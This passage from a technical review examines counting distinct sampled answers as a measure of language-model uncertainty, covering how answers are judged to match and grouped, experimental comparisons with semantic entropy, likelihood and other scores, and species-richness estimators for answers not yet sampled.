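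Another approach compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting false answers to questions about images, links answers whose embeddings are close enough. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) tries several numbers of groups and keeps the grouping that best separates the answers. General-purpose embeddings respond more to the topic of a sentence than to the one fact that matters, so "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" can get similar embeddings. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, the original and altered versions had a mean similarity of 0.91. Token F1 makes the same kind of error with dates.

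### Judges of answer equivalence

An answer-equivalence model is trained to predict whether two answers to a given question are interchangeable. Cole and colleagues mention this kind of model as an alternative to exact match, calling it an "answer-span equivalence model". A span here is the piece of text given as an answer, and the term does not refer to checking whether one span contains another. For their repetition score, they briefly tried the model built by Bulian and colleagues, but it did not meaningfully improve calibration.

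Bulian and colleagues showed raters a question, a passage, a reference answer and a candidate answer. The raters judged whether the candidate conveyed at least the same information as the reference, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. They then trained BEM (short for BERT matching), a small language model, on 9,090 of these examples. BEM takes the question and both answers and returns a probability that the candidate is acceptable.

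If such a judge is given the question, it can accept "secondary school" as a match for "secondary school teachers" when the question is what type of teachers are retiring. The same two answers would differ if the question were about schools. Word-overlap rules don't use the question, so they give the pair an F1 of 0.8 in both cases.

BEM learns to let a candidate answer replace the reference if it adds relevant detail, but not if it omits relevant detail. This suits grading, where one answer is known to be right. No sampled answer has that status, so whoever counts the samples must choose whether two answers need to match in only one direction or in both. Requiring both gives more groups. Bulian and colleagues also saw in a small experiment that BEM generally accepts more specific answers from generative models, including details that may be invented. If the reference is "1998", a judge that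 does this could accept both "1 October 1998" and "3 November 1998".

Hoche and colleagues train a model to judge whether two answers match, without asking anyone to compare answers. They sample several answers to each question, have a larger model mark each one right or wrong, and train an embedding model to place right answers close together and wrong ones further away. Two answers match if their similarity exceeds 0.5. The method assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing. That is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but false for a request to name a piece by Beethoven, where training would place different correct answers close together. The training examples don't include pairs of wrong answers, but Hoche and colleagues report that the finished model still groups identical wrong answers.

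A general-purpose language model can also judge whether answers match, with no special training. McCabe and colleagues describe a version that asks the model whether one answer entails the other. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) instead asks, "Do Answer 1 and Answer 2 give the same answer to the question?", and uses the probability of "yes" relative to "no". It puts this question to several variants of a model and builds two groupings. The finer grouping counts two answers as the same only if the lower end of the variants' probabilities is at least one half, while the coarser one requires this only of the upper end. The difference between the two counts roughly shows how much K depends on doubtful matches.

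### When matches form chains

K is the number of separate groups of answers, but most of these rules only compare pairs. Going from pairs to groups is simple if the rule is transitive, meaning that whenever A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) notes that comparing raw strings is transitive. Exact match is too, because it turns each answer into a standard string and checks whether the strings are equal. The same is true of any rule that labels each answer separately and then checks whether the labels are equal. The function B that Nakkiran and colleagues use to define the answer distribution works this way.

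When a rule scores answers in pairs, two answers can match a third without matching each other. If answers match when one contains the other, "Sir Alexander Fleming" and "Scottish scientist Alexander Fleming" both match "Alexander Fleming" but not each other. Under an F1 threshold of 0.5, "July 20, 1969" matches "July 21, 1969", which matches "July 21, 1970", although the first and last dates share only the month. With enough intermediate dates, such a chain could connect almost any two dates.

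Matching answers by meaning has the same problem. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model is asked which city had Zeus as its patron god. "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones, and "Olympia, Greece" has something in common with both. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes matching in these methods as transitive, which is true of sameness of meaning in principle but not of a model's judgements. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their model sometimes matches answers that are not quite equivalent, so the groups might depend on the order in which answers are compared. They report seeing no noticeable problem when they inspected the output.

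Without transitivity, the procedure that turns matching pairs into groups becomes part of the matching rule. *HEDGE* matches answers by mutual entailment and puts two answers in the same group if any chain of matches connects them. *Cleanse* (2025) adds an answer to a group if it matches at least one member, and justifies this by assuming transitivity. The results can differ when a new answer matches members of two existing groups, because linking chains merges those groups, while adding the answer to only one of them keeps them separate. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) also requires only one matching member, but then breaks up the larger groups.

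Another option is to compare each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, as Kuhn and colleagues do. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons, each with two entailment checks, but if all ten answers have the same meaning, comparing them only with the first takes nine. *Propaganda AI* (2025) uses a similar procedure. The result can depend on which answer comes first. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* makes the result less arbitrary by processing answers from most to least probable, so each group's most probable member represents it.

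The strictest option requires every pair in a group to match. This prevents chains, but an answer may fit equally well into two groups. If two answers match when one contains the other, "Alexander Fleming" could be grouped with "Sir Alexander Fleming" or "Scottish scientist Alexander Fleming", but not both, because neither longer answer contains the other.

These procedures give different counts for the penicillin answers, where the last column uses the smallest number of groups in which every pair matches:

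| Rule | Linking chains | First member, in the order first listed | First member, in the order giving most groups | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span containment | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| F1 of at least 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| F1 of at least 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

When the rule is containment and each new answer is compared with the first member of a group, the count is 4 if "Alexander Fleming" or "Fleming" is the earliest of the six Fleming answers, and 5 if one of the two longer forms is. In a random order, one of the longer forms comes first a third of the time. Two runs that produce the same ten answers in a different order can therefore get different diversity scores.

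The count can be correct even when the groups are wrong. If the threshold is 0.4 and the samples begin with "Alexander Graham Bell", followed by the three copies of "Alexander Fleming", all three copies join Bell's group because their F1 with his name is exactly 0.4. The other three Fleming answers form their own group, since none of them matches Bell. K is then 4, the same count that a careful reader would give, but only because a wrong merge and a wrong split cancel out. The error would show up in a measure that uses group sizes, such as the share of the most common answer, which falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

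### Coarser groupings

One grouping is coarser than another if it only merges the other's groups and never splits them. A coarser grouping can never raise K. Each coarser group contains at least one whole finer group, and no finer group belongs to two coarser groups, so there can't be more coarser groups than finer ones.

When answers are grouped by chains of matches, lowering the F1 threshold adds matches and removes none, so it can only merge groups. K therefore could not rise as the threshold dropped, and it fell from 7 to 4 to 3. Chaining F1 or containment matches also never gives more groups than exact match on the same cleaned-up strings, because identical strings match under all three rules.

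The guarantee does not hold when each answer is compared only with the first member of each group, so relaxing the rule can raise the count. For example, four samples might give, in order, "Alexander Graham Bell", "Alexander Fleming", "Fleming" and "Scottish bacteriologist Sir Alexander Fleming". At a threshold of 0.5, the Bell answer forms its own group and the last two answers match "Alexander Fleming", so K = 2. At 0.4, "Alexander Fleming" joins Bell's group. The last two answers match neither Bell (F1 of 0 and 0.25) nor each other (0.33), so each starts a new group and K rises to 3.

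According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), splitting one answer into several groups makes a model look less confident than it is, and merging different answers makes it look more confident. A lower count is therefore not necessarily better. If a rule added one spurious group to every question, the ranking of the questions would not change, and neither would the AUROC, but errors usually vary between questions. A model can write a year in few ways but describe a protein's function in many, so exact match systematically makes the protein question look more uncertain.

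### How the two choices interact

The size of such errors depends on the number of samples. Suppose that a model is certain of one answer but has twenty equally likely ways of wording it. The expected-count formula then applies to wordings, and exact match finds 20 × (1 − 0.95^N) distinct answers on average. Compare this with a model that picks evenly among four different years and writes each in only one way:

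| N | Certain model, exact match | Certain model, count by meaning | Guessing model, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 1 | 4.0 |

Exact match makes the certain model look more uncertain than the guessing one, and extra samples widen the gap. Rarefaction doesn't fix this, because reducing the fifty samples to five still gives the certain model an expected count of 4.5 instead of 1. Getting the model to use fewer wordings helps, since with only two, exact match would never count more than two answers.

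Drawing more samples can also lower the count if the procedure groups answers that are linked only through another answer. Suppose that a model answers "1 October 1998" with probability 0.475, "3 November 1998" with probability 0.475, and just "1998" the remaining 5% of the time. Under containment, the two full dates are in separate groups until "1998" appears and connects them. The chance that it has appeared is 23% after five samples, 40% after ten and 92% after fifty. The expected count therefore falls from 1.73 to 1.60 and then to 1.08, and the model seems to become more certain as sampling continues. Under exact match, an extra sample either starts a new group or joins an existing one, so it can never reduce K.

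## Experiments on how well the count predicts errors

To test the count, researchers fix the number of samples per question and the rule for deciding when two answers match. They then grade the model's answers and check whether the questions it gets wrong produce more distinct answers, which they usually do. But other scores computed from similar samples usually predict errors better, and on some recent models the difference is large.

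### Distinct answers on right and wrong questions

Kuhn and colleagues ran an early test with the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open language model from Meta. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, and CoQA, which asks about a passage that the model could read. For each question they drew ten answers and grouped them by mutual entailment. They graded a separately generated answer, counting it as right if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer.

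| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| Average K, questions answered correctly | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average K, questions answered wrongly | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of the count | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |

On TriviaQA, these averages correspond to diversity scores of 0.81 for correctly answered questions and 0.61 for the others. On CoQA, the scores are 0.87 and 0.82, so the gap for telling the two groups apart is much smaller.

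The low averages on CoQA also imply many ties. K is at least 1, so an average of 1.27 means that at most 27% of the correctly answered questions had more than one distinct answer, and at least 73% had K = 1. By the same reasoning, at least 23% of the wrongly answered questions also had K = 1. The count can't tell these right and wrong answers apart.

The version of semantic entropy in this test can give different scores to questions whose ten answers all fall into one group, because its formula depends on the probability that the model assigned to the sampled text. The discrete form would be 0 for all of these questions. Some of semantic entropy's lead may therefore come from its access to token probabilities, and a user who sees only the text would not get that part of the lead.

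Grading errors make the CoQA result harder to interpret. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 200 answers from each collection by hand, the automatic grades were right 96% of the time on TriviaQA but 89% on CoQA. The automatic method marked about 18% of CoQA answers as wrong, so an 11% grading error rate could affect a large share of the answers marked wrong. Random grading errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5, which may be one reason both measures did worse on CoQA.

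### Counting with partial matches

Lin and colleagues tested the count on more models, including GPT-3.5, with twenty samples per question. They measured how accuracy improves when a system refuses the questions that look most uncertain, averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers over all refusal rates. Refusing at random leaves accuracy unchanged, and refusing in the best possible order sets a ceiling. These are some of their results, in percent:

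| Model and questions | Random order | Count | Semantic entropy | Eigenvalue sum | Best possible order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, TriviaQA | 76.2 | 91.4 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 96.5 |
| LLaMA 2, CoQA | 78.7 | 83.7 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 96.9 |
| LLaMA 2, Natural Questions | 44.1 | 57.6 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 77.6 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 87.4 | 93.2 | – | 95.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 79.8 | 80.7 | – | 88.8 | 97.5 |

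Natural Questions is a collection of real Google searches whose answers are in Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues report no semantic entropy result for GPT-3.5 because they had no access to its token probabilities.

The count did better than random refusal but worse than the eigenvalue sum in all twelve combinations of model and question set tested. With GPT-3.5 on CoQA, the count achieved only about 5% of the possible improvement, while the eigenvalue sum achieved about half. A simple average of the word overlap between answers also did better than the count in all twelve combinations.

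The eigenvalue sum is a version of K that allows partial matches. An entailment model gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1, and these similarities form a matrix W. Let D be the diagonal matrix of W's row sums and I the identity matrix. The score is then

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ_k), where the λ_k are the eigenvalues of L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2).

If every similarity is exactly 0 or 1 and the answers fall into clean groups, each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0, and its other eigenvalues are all 1. The sum is then exactly K, the number of groups. For two answers with similarity s, the sum is 2/(1 + s), which is 2 when they have nothing in common, 1 when they match, and 1.33 when s = 0.5.

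When any two answers either match fully or not at all, the eigenvalue sum ignores group sizes, just as K does. A 7, 1, 1, 1 split and a 3, 3, 2, 2 split would both score 4. The sum's advantage over K must therefore come from partial matches. This suggests that the count loses a good deal of information when a matching rule reduces degrees of similarity to a yes or no, in addition to what it loses by ignoring how often each answer appears.

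### Diversity, repetition and likelihood

In 2023, Cole and colleagues compared the diversity score with two main alternatives: the repetition score, which is based on the greedy answer, and likelihood, the probability the model assigned to the text of its answer. They used Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and showed it a few example questions and answers before each question. For the diversity and repetition scores, they drew ten samples at a temperature of 0.5 and compared answers by exact match.

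Cole and colleagues used TriviaQA and questions from Natural Questions that human raters had judged unambiguous. They also used AmbigQA, which is drawn from Natural Questions but includes many questions with more than one reasonable interpretation. For AmbigQA, the examples showed the model how to state an interpretation before answering, and an answer counted as right if it was right under any listed interpretation. They then repeated part of the test with Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained to follow instructions.

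| Model and questions | AUROC: likelihood | AUROC: diversity | AUROC: repetition | C@80: likelihood | C@80: diversity | C@80: repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, Natural Questions | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 44.2 | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| PaLM, TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.829 | 0.844 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| PaLM, AmbigQA | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.821 | 17.4 | 16.1 | 26.2 |
| Flan-PaLM, Natural Questions | 0.833 | 0.807 | 0.797 | 70.7 | 74.7 | 71.2 |
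| Flan-PaLM, AmbigQA | 0.698 | 0.718 | 0.794 | 27.3 | 28.1 | 52.9 |

On the unambiguous questions, the three scores were close. Likelihood ranked the answers best on Natural Questions, even though it needs only one answer and the other two scores need ten more. With Flan-PaLM, diversity did slightly better than repetition on these questions by both metrics.

On AmbigQA, the repetition score predicted Flan-PaLM's errors better than the diversity score did. A system that has to stay at least 80% accurate could answer 529 of every 1,000 questions if it used repetition, but only 281 if it used diversity (a measure called C@80). The difference in AUROC was smaller, with 0.794 for repetition and 0.718 for diversity. C@80 may exaggerate the difference because so many questions tie on the diversity score.

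The difference probably arises because only the repetition score depends on the answer being evaluated. If the greedy answer matches only one of ten samples, the repetition score is 0.1, but the diversity score is 0.8 if the other nine samples all agree on a different answer. Such disagreements may be more common for ambiguous questions, since the greedy run and the samples can settle on different interpretations. This explanation is an inference, because Cole and colleagues did not test the cause.

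A fourth score, self-verification, has the model look at its sampled answers and judge whether the greedy answer is true. It did much worse than the other three on Natural Questions, with an AUROC of 0.712 and a C@80 of 9.0.

Model size had little effect on how well diversity ranked answers. On Natural Questions, its AUROC was 0.813 for PaLM with 8 billion parameters, 0.826 with 62 billion and 0.814 with 540 billion. Across the same three sizes, accuracy rose from 16.0% to 38.8% to 51.7%, and C@80 rose from 0.8 to 24.2 to 44.8. A higher C@80 can therefore reflect a more accurate model rather than a better uncertainty score. The same applies to Flan-PaLM, whose C@80 on Natural Questions was much higher than PaLM's although its AUROC was slightly lower.

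The answer format mattered more for likelihood than for the sampling scores. When the prompt had the model write a long answer before the short one, the AUROC of likelihood on Natural Questions fell from 0.843 to 0.656. The AUROC of diversity fell only from 0.814 to 0.793, and that of repetition rose to 0.848.

A follow-up on questions about photographs gave a different ranking. In *Selectively Answering Visual Questions*, Eisenschlos, Maina and colleagues (2024) used a collection of questions that blind people had asked about their own photos. They drew ten samples at a temperature of 0.7, again compared answers by exact match, and defined repetition as the share of samples that gave the most common answer. Two of the models saw the photos, while two text-only models got written captions.

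| Model | Input | AUROC: likelihood | AUROC: diversity | AUROC: repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Photo | 0.688 | 0.704 | 0.693 |
| Flamingo | Photo | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| PaLM 2 | Caption | 0.575 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Falcon | Caption | 0.738 | 0.862 | 0.840 |

Diversity did slightly better than repetition for all four models, so ignoring frequencies does not always hurt performance. This version of repetition is less closely tied to the answer being evaluated, which may be why it lost the advantage it had on AmbigQA. Likelihood did far better than both sampling scores for Flamingo and far worse for PaLM 2, so none of the three is a safe default.

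The PaLM 2 results also show the effect of ties. With the diversity score, the system could cover 10.1% of the questions whether the required accuracy was 60%, 70% or 80%. A plausible explanation is that these were the questions with K = 1, and that adding the next block of tied questions brought accuracy below 60%.

### More samples, better ranking, worse calibration

Cole and colleagues repeated the PaLM comparison with three, five and eight samples. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE:

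| N | Natural Questions, diversity | Natural Questions, repetition | AmbigQA, diversity | AmbigQA, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.749 / 0.132 | 0.789 / 0.155 | 0.650 / 0.297 | 0.769 / 0.152 |
| 5 | 0.791 / 0.086 | 0.811 / 0.116 | 0.719 / 0.218 | 0.801 / 0.130 |
| 8 | 0.806 / 0.125 | 0.826 / 0.099 | 0.755 / 0.148 | 0.815 / 0.120 |
| 10 | 0.814 / 0.152 | 0.830 / 0.103 | 0.767 / 0.114 | 0.821 / 0.120 |

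More samples improved the ranking in every column, and most of the gain came by the fifth sample. The diversity score improved more than the repetition score, but it started lower. On AmbigQA, the repetition score with three samples ranked answers about as well as the diversity score with ten.

Calibration changed differently as the number of samples grew. On Natural Questions, the diversity score's ECE fell from 0.132 to 0.086 with five samples, then rose to 0.152. On AmbigQA, it fell throughout. Cole and colleagues don't explain these changes, but they probably occur because the score drifts upward as samples are added. Its ceiling of 0.67 with three samples is too low for questions the model reliably gets right, while with many samples the scores are too high for questions on which it is guessing.

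A small calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose a model always gives the right answer to half of the questions. On the other half, it picks one of four answers with equal probability each time, and only one of the four is right.

| N | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.900 | 0.35 |

With three samples, a model that is guessing gives the same answer every time on one question in sixteen, and the count can't distinguish those questions from ones the model knows. Taking more samples removes nearly all of these coincidences, which improves the ranking. But going from three to ten samples also raises the average diversity score of the guessed questions from 0.23 to 0.62, while accuracy on them stays at 25%.

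The turning point depends on how widely the guesses spread. If the model picked among twenty answers instead of four, with a quarter of them right, the average score of the guessed questions would not reach 0.25 until the thirteenth sample, and the ECE would still be falling at ten samples. That resembles the AmbigQA result, although the real answer distributions are surely less regular. With enough samples, the ECE on AmbigQA would have to rise too, because the ECE approaches the model's error rate as the diversity score approaches 1. The error rate was 55% on AmbigQA and 48% on Natural Questions.

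The repetition score does not drift this way. Its ECE fell by about 0.05 on Natural Questions and 0.03 on AmbigQA, then levelled off after eight samples.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. With a few hundred graded questions, a developer can replace each diversity score with the accuracy observed at that score. Eisenschlos and colleagues likewise say that calibration error can be fixed afterwards and is arguably the least practical of their metrics. However, the developer would have to redo this conversion whenever the number of samples changed.

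Lin and colleagues also varied the number of samples, with less encouraging results for the count. With LLaMA on TriviaQA, the count seemed to predict less well as the number of samples grew, though the trend was roughly flat across all their models and question sets. They graded every sampled answer rather than one greedy answer, and they say the apparent decline arose because the count predicted the quality of the first few LLaMA answers unusually well. Different matching rules might also partly explain why their results differ from those of Cole and colleagues, since Lin and colleagues grouped answers by entailment, which left fewer groups to count.

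Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy with up to twenty samples on CoQA, using three smaller OPT models, and found no significant improvement beyond ten. This gives some support to the common choice of ten, but they did not test the raw count this way.

### Temperature

Temperature affects the count in much the same way as the number of samples, because it changes how often rare answers appear. Take the two questions compared earlier. Question A has four equally likely answers, and question B has one answer with a probability of 0.70 and thirty with 0.01 each. If each answer is a single token, temperature acts directly on these probabilities, and the expected counts for ten samples are:

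| Temperature | E[K], question A | E[K], question B | Probability of B's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.77 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.77 | 3.87 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 3.77 | 7.88 | 0.22 |

Question A doesn't change, because equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature. Question B looks nearly certain at the lower temperature but far more uncertain than A at the higher one. If the model is calibrated at a temperature of 1, its best answer is more reliable on B than on A. The lower temperature therefore gives the better ranking here, because it suppresses the rare answers that would otherwise dominate the count.

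Lowering the temperature also makes the scores less suitable as probabilities. At 0.5, B's most common answer would have a repetition score of about 0.99, although it is right only 70% of the time.

Kuhn and colleagues found that entropy measures worked best at a temperature of 0.5 on both question sets. Higher temperatures produced more varied but less accurate answers. They didn't test the count at different temperatures, so its best setting can only be inferred from these related measures. A different sampling method that concentrated on likely text acted much like a very low temperature. It roughly halved the variety of the answers and lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.758 to 0.735.

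The matching rule also becomes less accurate at high temperatures. At a temperature of 1.5, many of OPT's answers on CoQA were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. The entailment model classified only 61% of the pairs correctly, compared with more than 92% at lower temperatures, so K was unreliable even as a count of the distinct answers in the sample.

### Newer models

Recent work often omits the raw count. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, review methods that need only a model's text, and list semantic entropy and the eigenvalue sum but not the count. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* still includes the count, along with an estimator that corrects for answers missing from the sample.

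*Why Don't You Know?* provides the most direct evidence on newer models. It compares sixteen uncertainty methods on 539 questions, each with a single right answer that human annotators checked. The models had to reply in one short sentence, and GPT-5 graded the replies. "Stated confidence" in the table below is the probability a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC: count | AUROC: semantic entropy | AUROC: eigenvalue sum | AUROC: likelihood | AUROC: stated confidence |
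|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.842 | 0.796 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0% | 0.743 | 0.804 | 0.772 | 0.778 | 0.723 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.7% | 0.725 | 0.767 | 0.726 | 0.772 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.5% | 0.822 | 0.847 | 0.869 | 0.812 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 0.620 | 0.731 | 0.737 | 0.722 | 0.921 |

The count still helps predict errors. For the four open models, its AUROC is in the same range as the 0.79 and 0.66 that Kuhn and colleagues found for OPT, though the questions are different. But its average over the five models is 0.74, the lowest of all sixteen methods, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.78 for likelihood. Likelihood needs only one answer, so on these results someone with access to token probabilities would usually have little reason to draw extra samples just to count distinct answers.

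GPT-4.1 has the weakest result for the count and the strongest for stated confidence. It made only 28 errors, so its AUROC for the count is imprecise, with a standard error of roughly 0.06. But the gap of 0.30 between the two methods is too large to dismiss as noise.

The main metric in *Why Don't You Know?* is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It measures how much of the possible accuracy gain a method achieves when a system refuses the questions the method rates most uncertain, up to 75% of all questions. Random refusal scores 0 and perfect refusal scores 1. The count averages 0.448, again the lowest of the sixteen methods, compared with 0.589 for semantic entropy.

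A smaller test covers GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason before answering and don't reveal their token probabilities:

| Method | PRR, GPT-5.4 | PRR, GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.441 | 0.340 |
| Eigenvalue sum | 0.729 | 0.506 |
| Average dissimilarity between answers | 0.690 | 0.623 |
| Stated confidence | 0.625 | 0.478 |

The count came last here as well, also behind a fifth method based on similarities between answers. The eigenvalue sum and the average dissimilarity are also computed from repeated answers, and both beat stated confidence on these two reasoning models. The samples evidently still contain useful information about errors, but much of it is lost when they are reduced to a number of groups.

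Semantic entropy doesn't always predict errors better than simpler measures. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B with direct answers and reports an AUROC of 0.85 for likelihood on one benchmark, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy.

Long answers are also a problem for the count. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) observes that newer models tend to write longer responses than older ones, and that the number of answer groups rises strongly with length. A longer answer has more details that can differ, so two responses may agree on the main point and still fail a test of mutual entailment. When nearly every sample forms its own group, K is close to N and the diversity score is close to 0, whether or not the model knows the answer. Discrete semantic entropy is affected in the same way, because it reaches its maximum whenever every group has one member. The prompt in *Why Don't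 You Know?* largely avoids this by asking for short answers, so its results may overstate how well the count predicts errors in the longer responses that these models usually write.

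## Estimating the answers that were not drawn

Ten samples may leave out answers that the model would give if asked again. In the penicillin example, the four answers drawn could be the only ones the model ever gives, or there could be many more. Ecologists call this the unseen-species problem. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a second trip.

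Eriksson points out that the quantity to estimate depends on the length of Corbet's second trip. If he catches only one more butterfly, it is the missing mass, the total probability of everything not yet seen. If he stays forever, it is the number of species that exist. For any trip in between, it is the number of new species he will meet before he leaves. A missing mass of 0.2 could belong to one unseen answer or to a thousand. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), which applies missing mass to language models, also calls missing mass and the number of new species fundamentally different targets.

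### The chance of a new answer

The usual estimate of the missing mass is the number of singletons divided by N. In 1953, I. J. Good published this estimate, building on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. The reasoning treats each of the ten samples in turn as if it had been drawn last. That sample would have been a new answer only if none of the other nine matched it, which means it is a singleton. The share of singletons is therefore the share of samples that would have been new. In the penicillin example, only Chain and Bell are singletons, so the estimated chance that an eleventh sample brings a new answer is 2/10 = 0.2.

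The algebra is short. Answer i appears exactly once in N samples with probability N p_i (1 − p_i)^(N−1). Adding this up over all answers and dividing by N gives

E[singletons]/N = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(N−1),

which is the expected missing mass after N − 1 samples. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore correct on average for one sample fewer than were drawn, and slightly too high for N samples, by at most 1/N on average.

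A single estimate from ten samples can be far off, though. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the mean squared error for the least favourable distribution at between 0.608/N and 0.618/N. At N = 10 that is a typical error of about 0.25, on a quantity that can only lie between 0 and 1. The paper also proves that no other estimator can push this worst case below 0.25/N, or a typical error of about 0.16. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a guarantee that holds for every distribution:

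|missing mass − estimate| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N), with probability at least 1 − γ.

With ten samples and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 1.7, so the bound guarantees nothing. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 2,600 samples, far more than is practical for checking one question. The real error is usually smaller than the bound.

### From missing probability to missing answers

Subtracting the missing mass from 1 gives the coverage, which is 0.8 for penicillin. If four answers are 80% of the total, the total is 4/0.8 = 5. Writing f₁ for the number of singletons, the Good-Turing count is

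K / (1 − f₁/N) = K·N/(N − f₁).

Good himself did not divide K by 1 − f₁/N to estimate the number of possible answers, according to Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*. Doing so treats two kinds of coverage as the same. The quantity 1 − f₁/N estimates the total probability of the answers already seen, as the derivation in *On species richness and rarefaction* makes explicit. Dividing K by it gives the number of possible answers only if it also equals the share of those answers that have been seen. McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the number of answers seen divided by the number possible, but estimate it with Good and Turing's formula.

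The two shares are equal when the answers seen are, on average, as likely as the answers missed, for example when all answers are equally likely. They are also equal when no answer is missed. Usually the answers seen are more likely than those missed, so the share of probability is larger than the share of answers, and the Good-Turing count is too low. Question B, with one answer at 0.70 and thirty at 0.01 each, is an extreme case. Ten samples cover about 73% of the probability on average but only 12% of the answers. In a typical draw, one answer appears seven times and three others appear once each, which gives a Good-Turing count of 5.7, although 31 answers are possible.

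Anne Chao's estimator also uses the number of answers seen exactly twice, f₂. Suppose that all answers are about equally likely and that each appears λ times on average. Under the Poisson distribution, the number of answers seen once is then λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice is λ/2 times the number seen once. Eliminating λ gives

number never seen ≈ f₁²/(2f₂).

For penicillin this is 2²/(2 × 1) = 2, for a total of 6. If the answers are not equally likely, the formula tends to underestimate the number of missing answers, so *An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species* describes it as a lower bound on the number of missing species. The formula divides by zero when no answer appears exactly twice, which is common with ten samples. The bias-corrected version in *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity* avoids this by using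 f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)).

The choice of estimator already matters for ten well-sorted answers, and matters much more when exact match does the sorting. Exact match puts three copies of "Alexander Fleming" together and leaves seven singletons:

| Estimator | Formula | Sorted by meaning (6, 2, 1, 1) | Exact match (3 and seven singletons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | K | 4 | 8 |
| Good-Turing | K·N/(N − f₁) | 5 | 26.7 |
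| Chao, classical | K + f₁²/(2f₂) | 6 | undefined |
| Chao, bias-corrected | K + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)) | 4.5 | 29 |
| Jackknife, first order | K + f₁ | 6 | 15 |

Exact match doubles the raw count but multiplies the Good-Turing count by more than five. A false split usually creates singletons, which raise K and lower the estimated coverage that K is divided by. With raw strings, "alexander fleming." counts as one more answer, and the Good-Turing count rises further, to 45. False merges have the opposite effect. If a loose rule puts Bell in Fleming's group, only one singleton is left, and the estimate is 3.3.

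Biologists who identify microbes from DNA have the same trouble. In *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Chiu and Chao (2016) explain that reading errors appear as new species seen once, and that these false singletons can raise the share of singletons above 60% of all species in a sample. They replace the observed number of singletons with an estimate based on the species seen two, three and four times. Ten answers are too few for this method, and in the exact-match case no answer appears two or four times. Some biologists discard all singletons, but doing so here would remove not only the false splits but also Chain and Bell, which are the kind of error the measurement is meant to find.

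### Correcting the entropy

Missing answers also bias estimates of entropy. The raw, or plug-in, estimate puts the observed shares into −Σ p log p as if they were the true probabilities. It is too low on average, especially when there are many rare answers. For question A, with four equally likely answers, the true entropy is 1.39 and the average raw estimate from ten samples is 1.22. For question B, the true value is 1.63 and the average estimate is only 0.91. Using the model's token probabilities doesn't remove this bias. The original semantic entropy rescales the probabilities of the observed groups to add up to 1, and McCabe and colleagues found that it underestimates in nearly the same way as the discrete form.

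The correction by Chao and Shen has two steps. It first multiplies each observed share by the estimated coverage C, which leaves room for unseen answers. It then divides each answer's contribution by the probability that an answer of that size would have appeared at all:

H = −Σ C p log(C p) / (1 − (1 − C p)^N).

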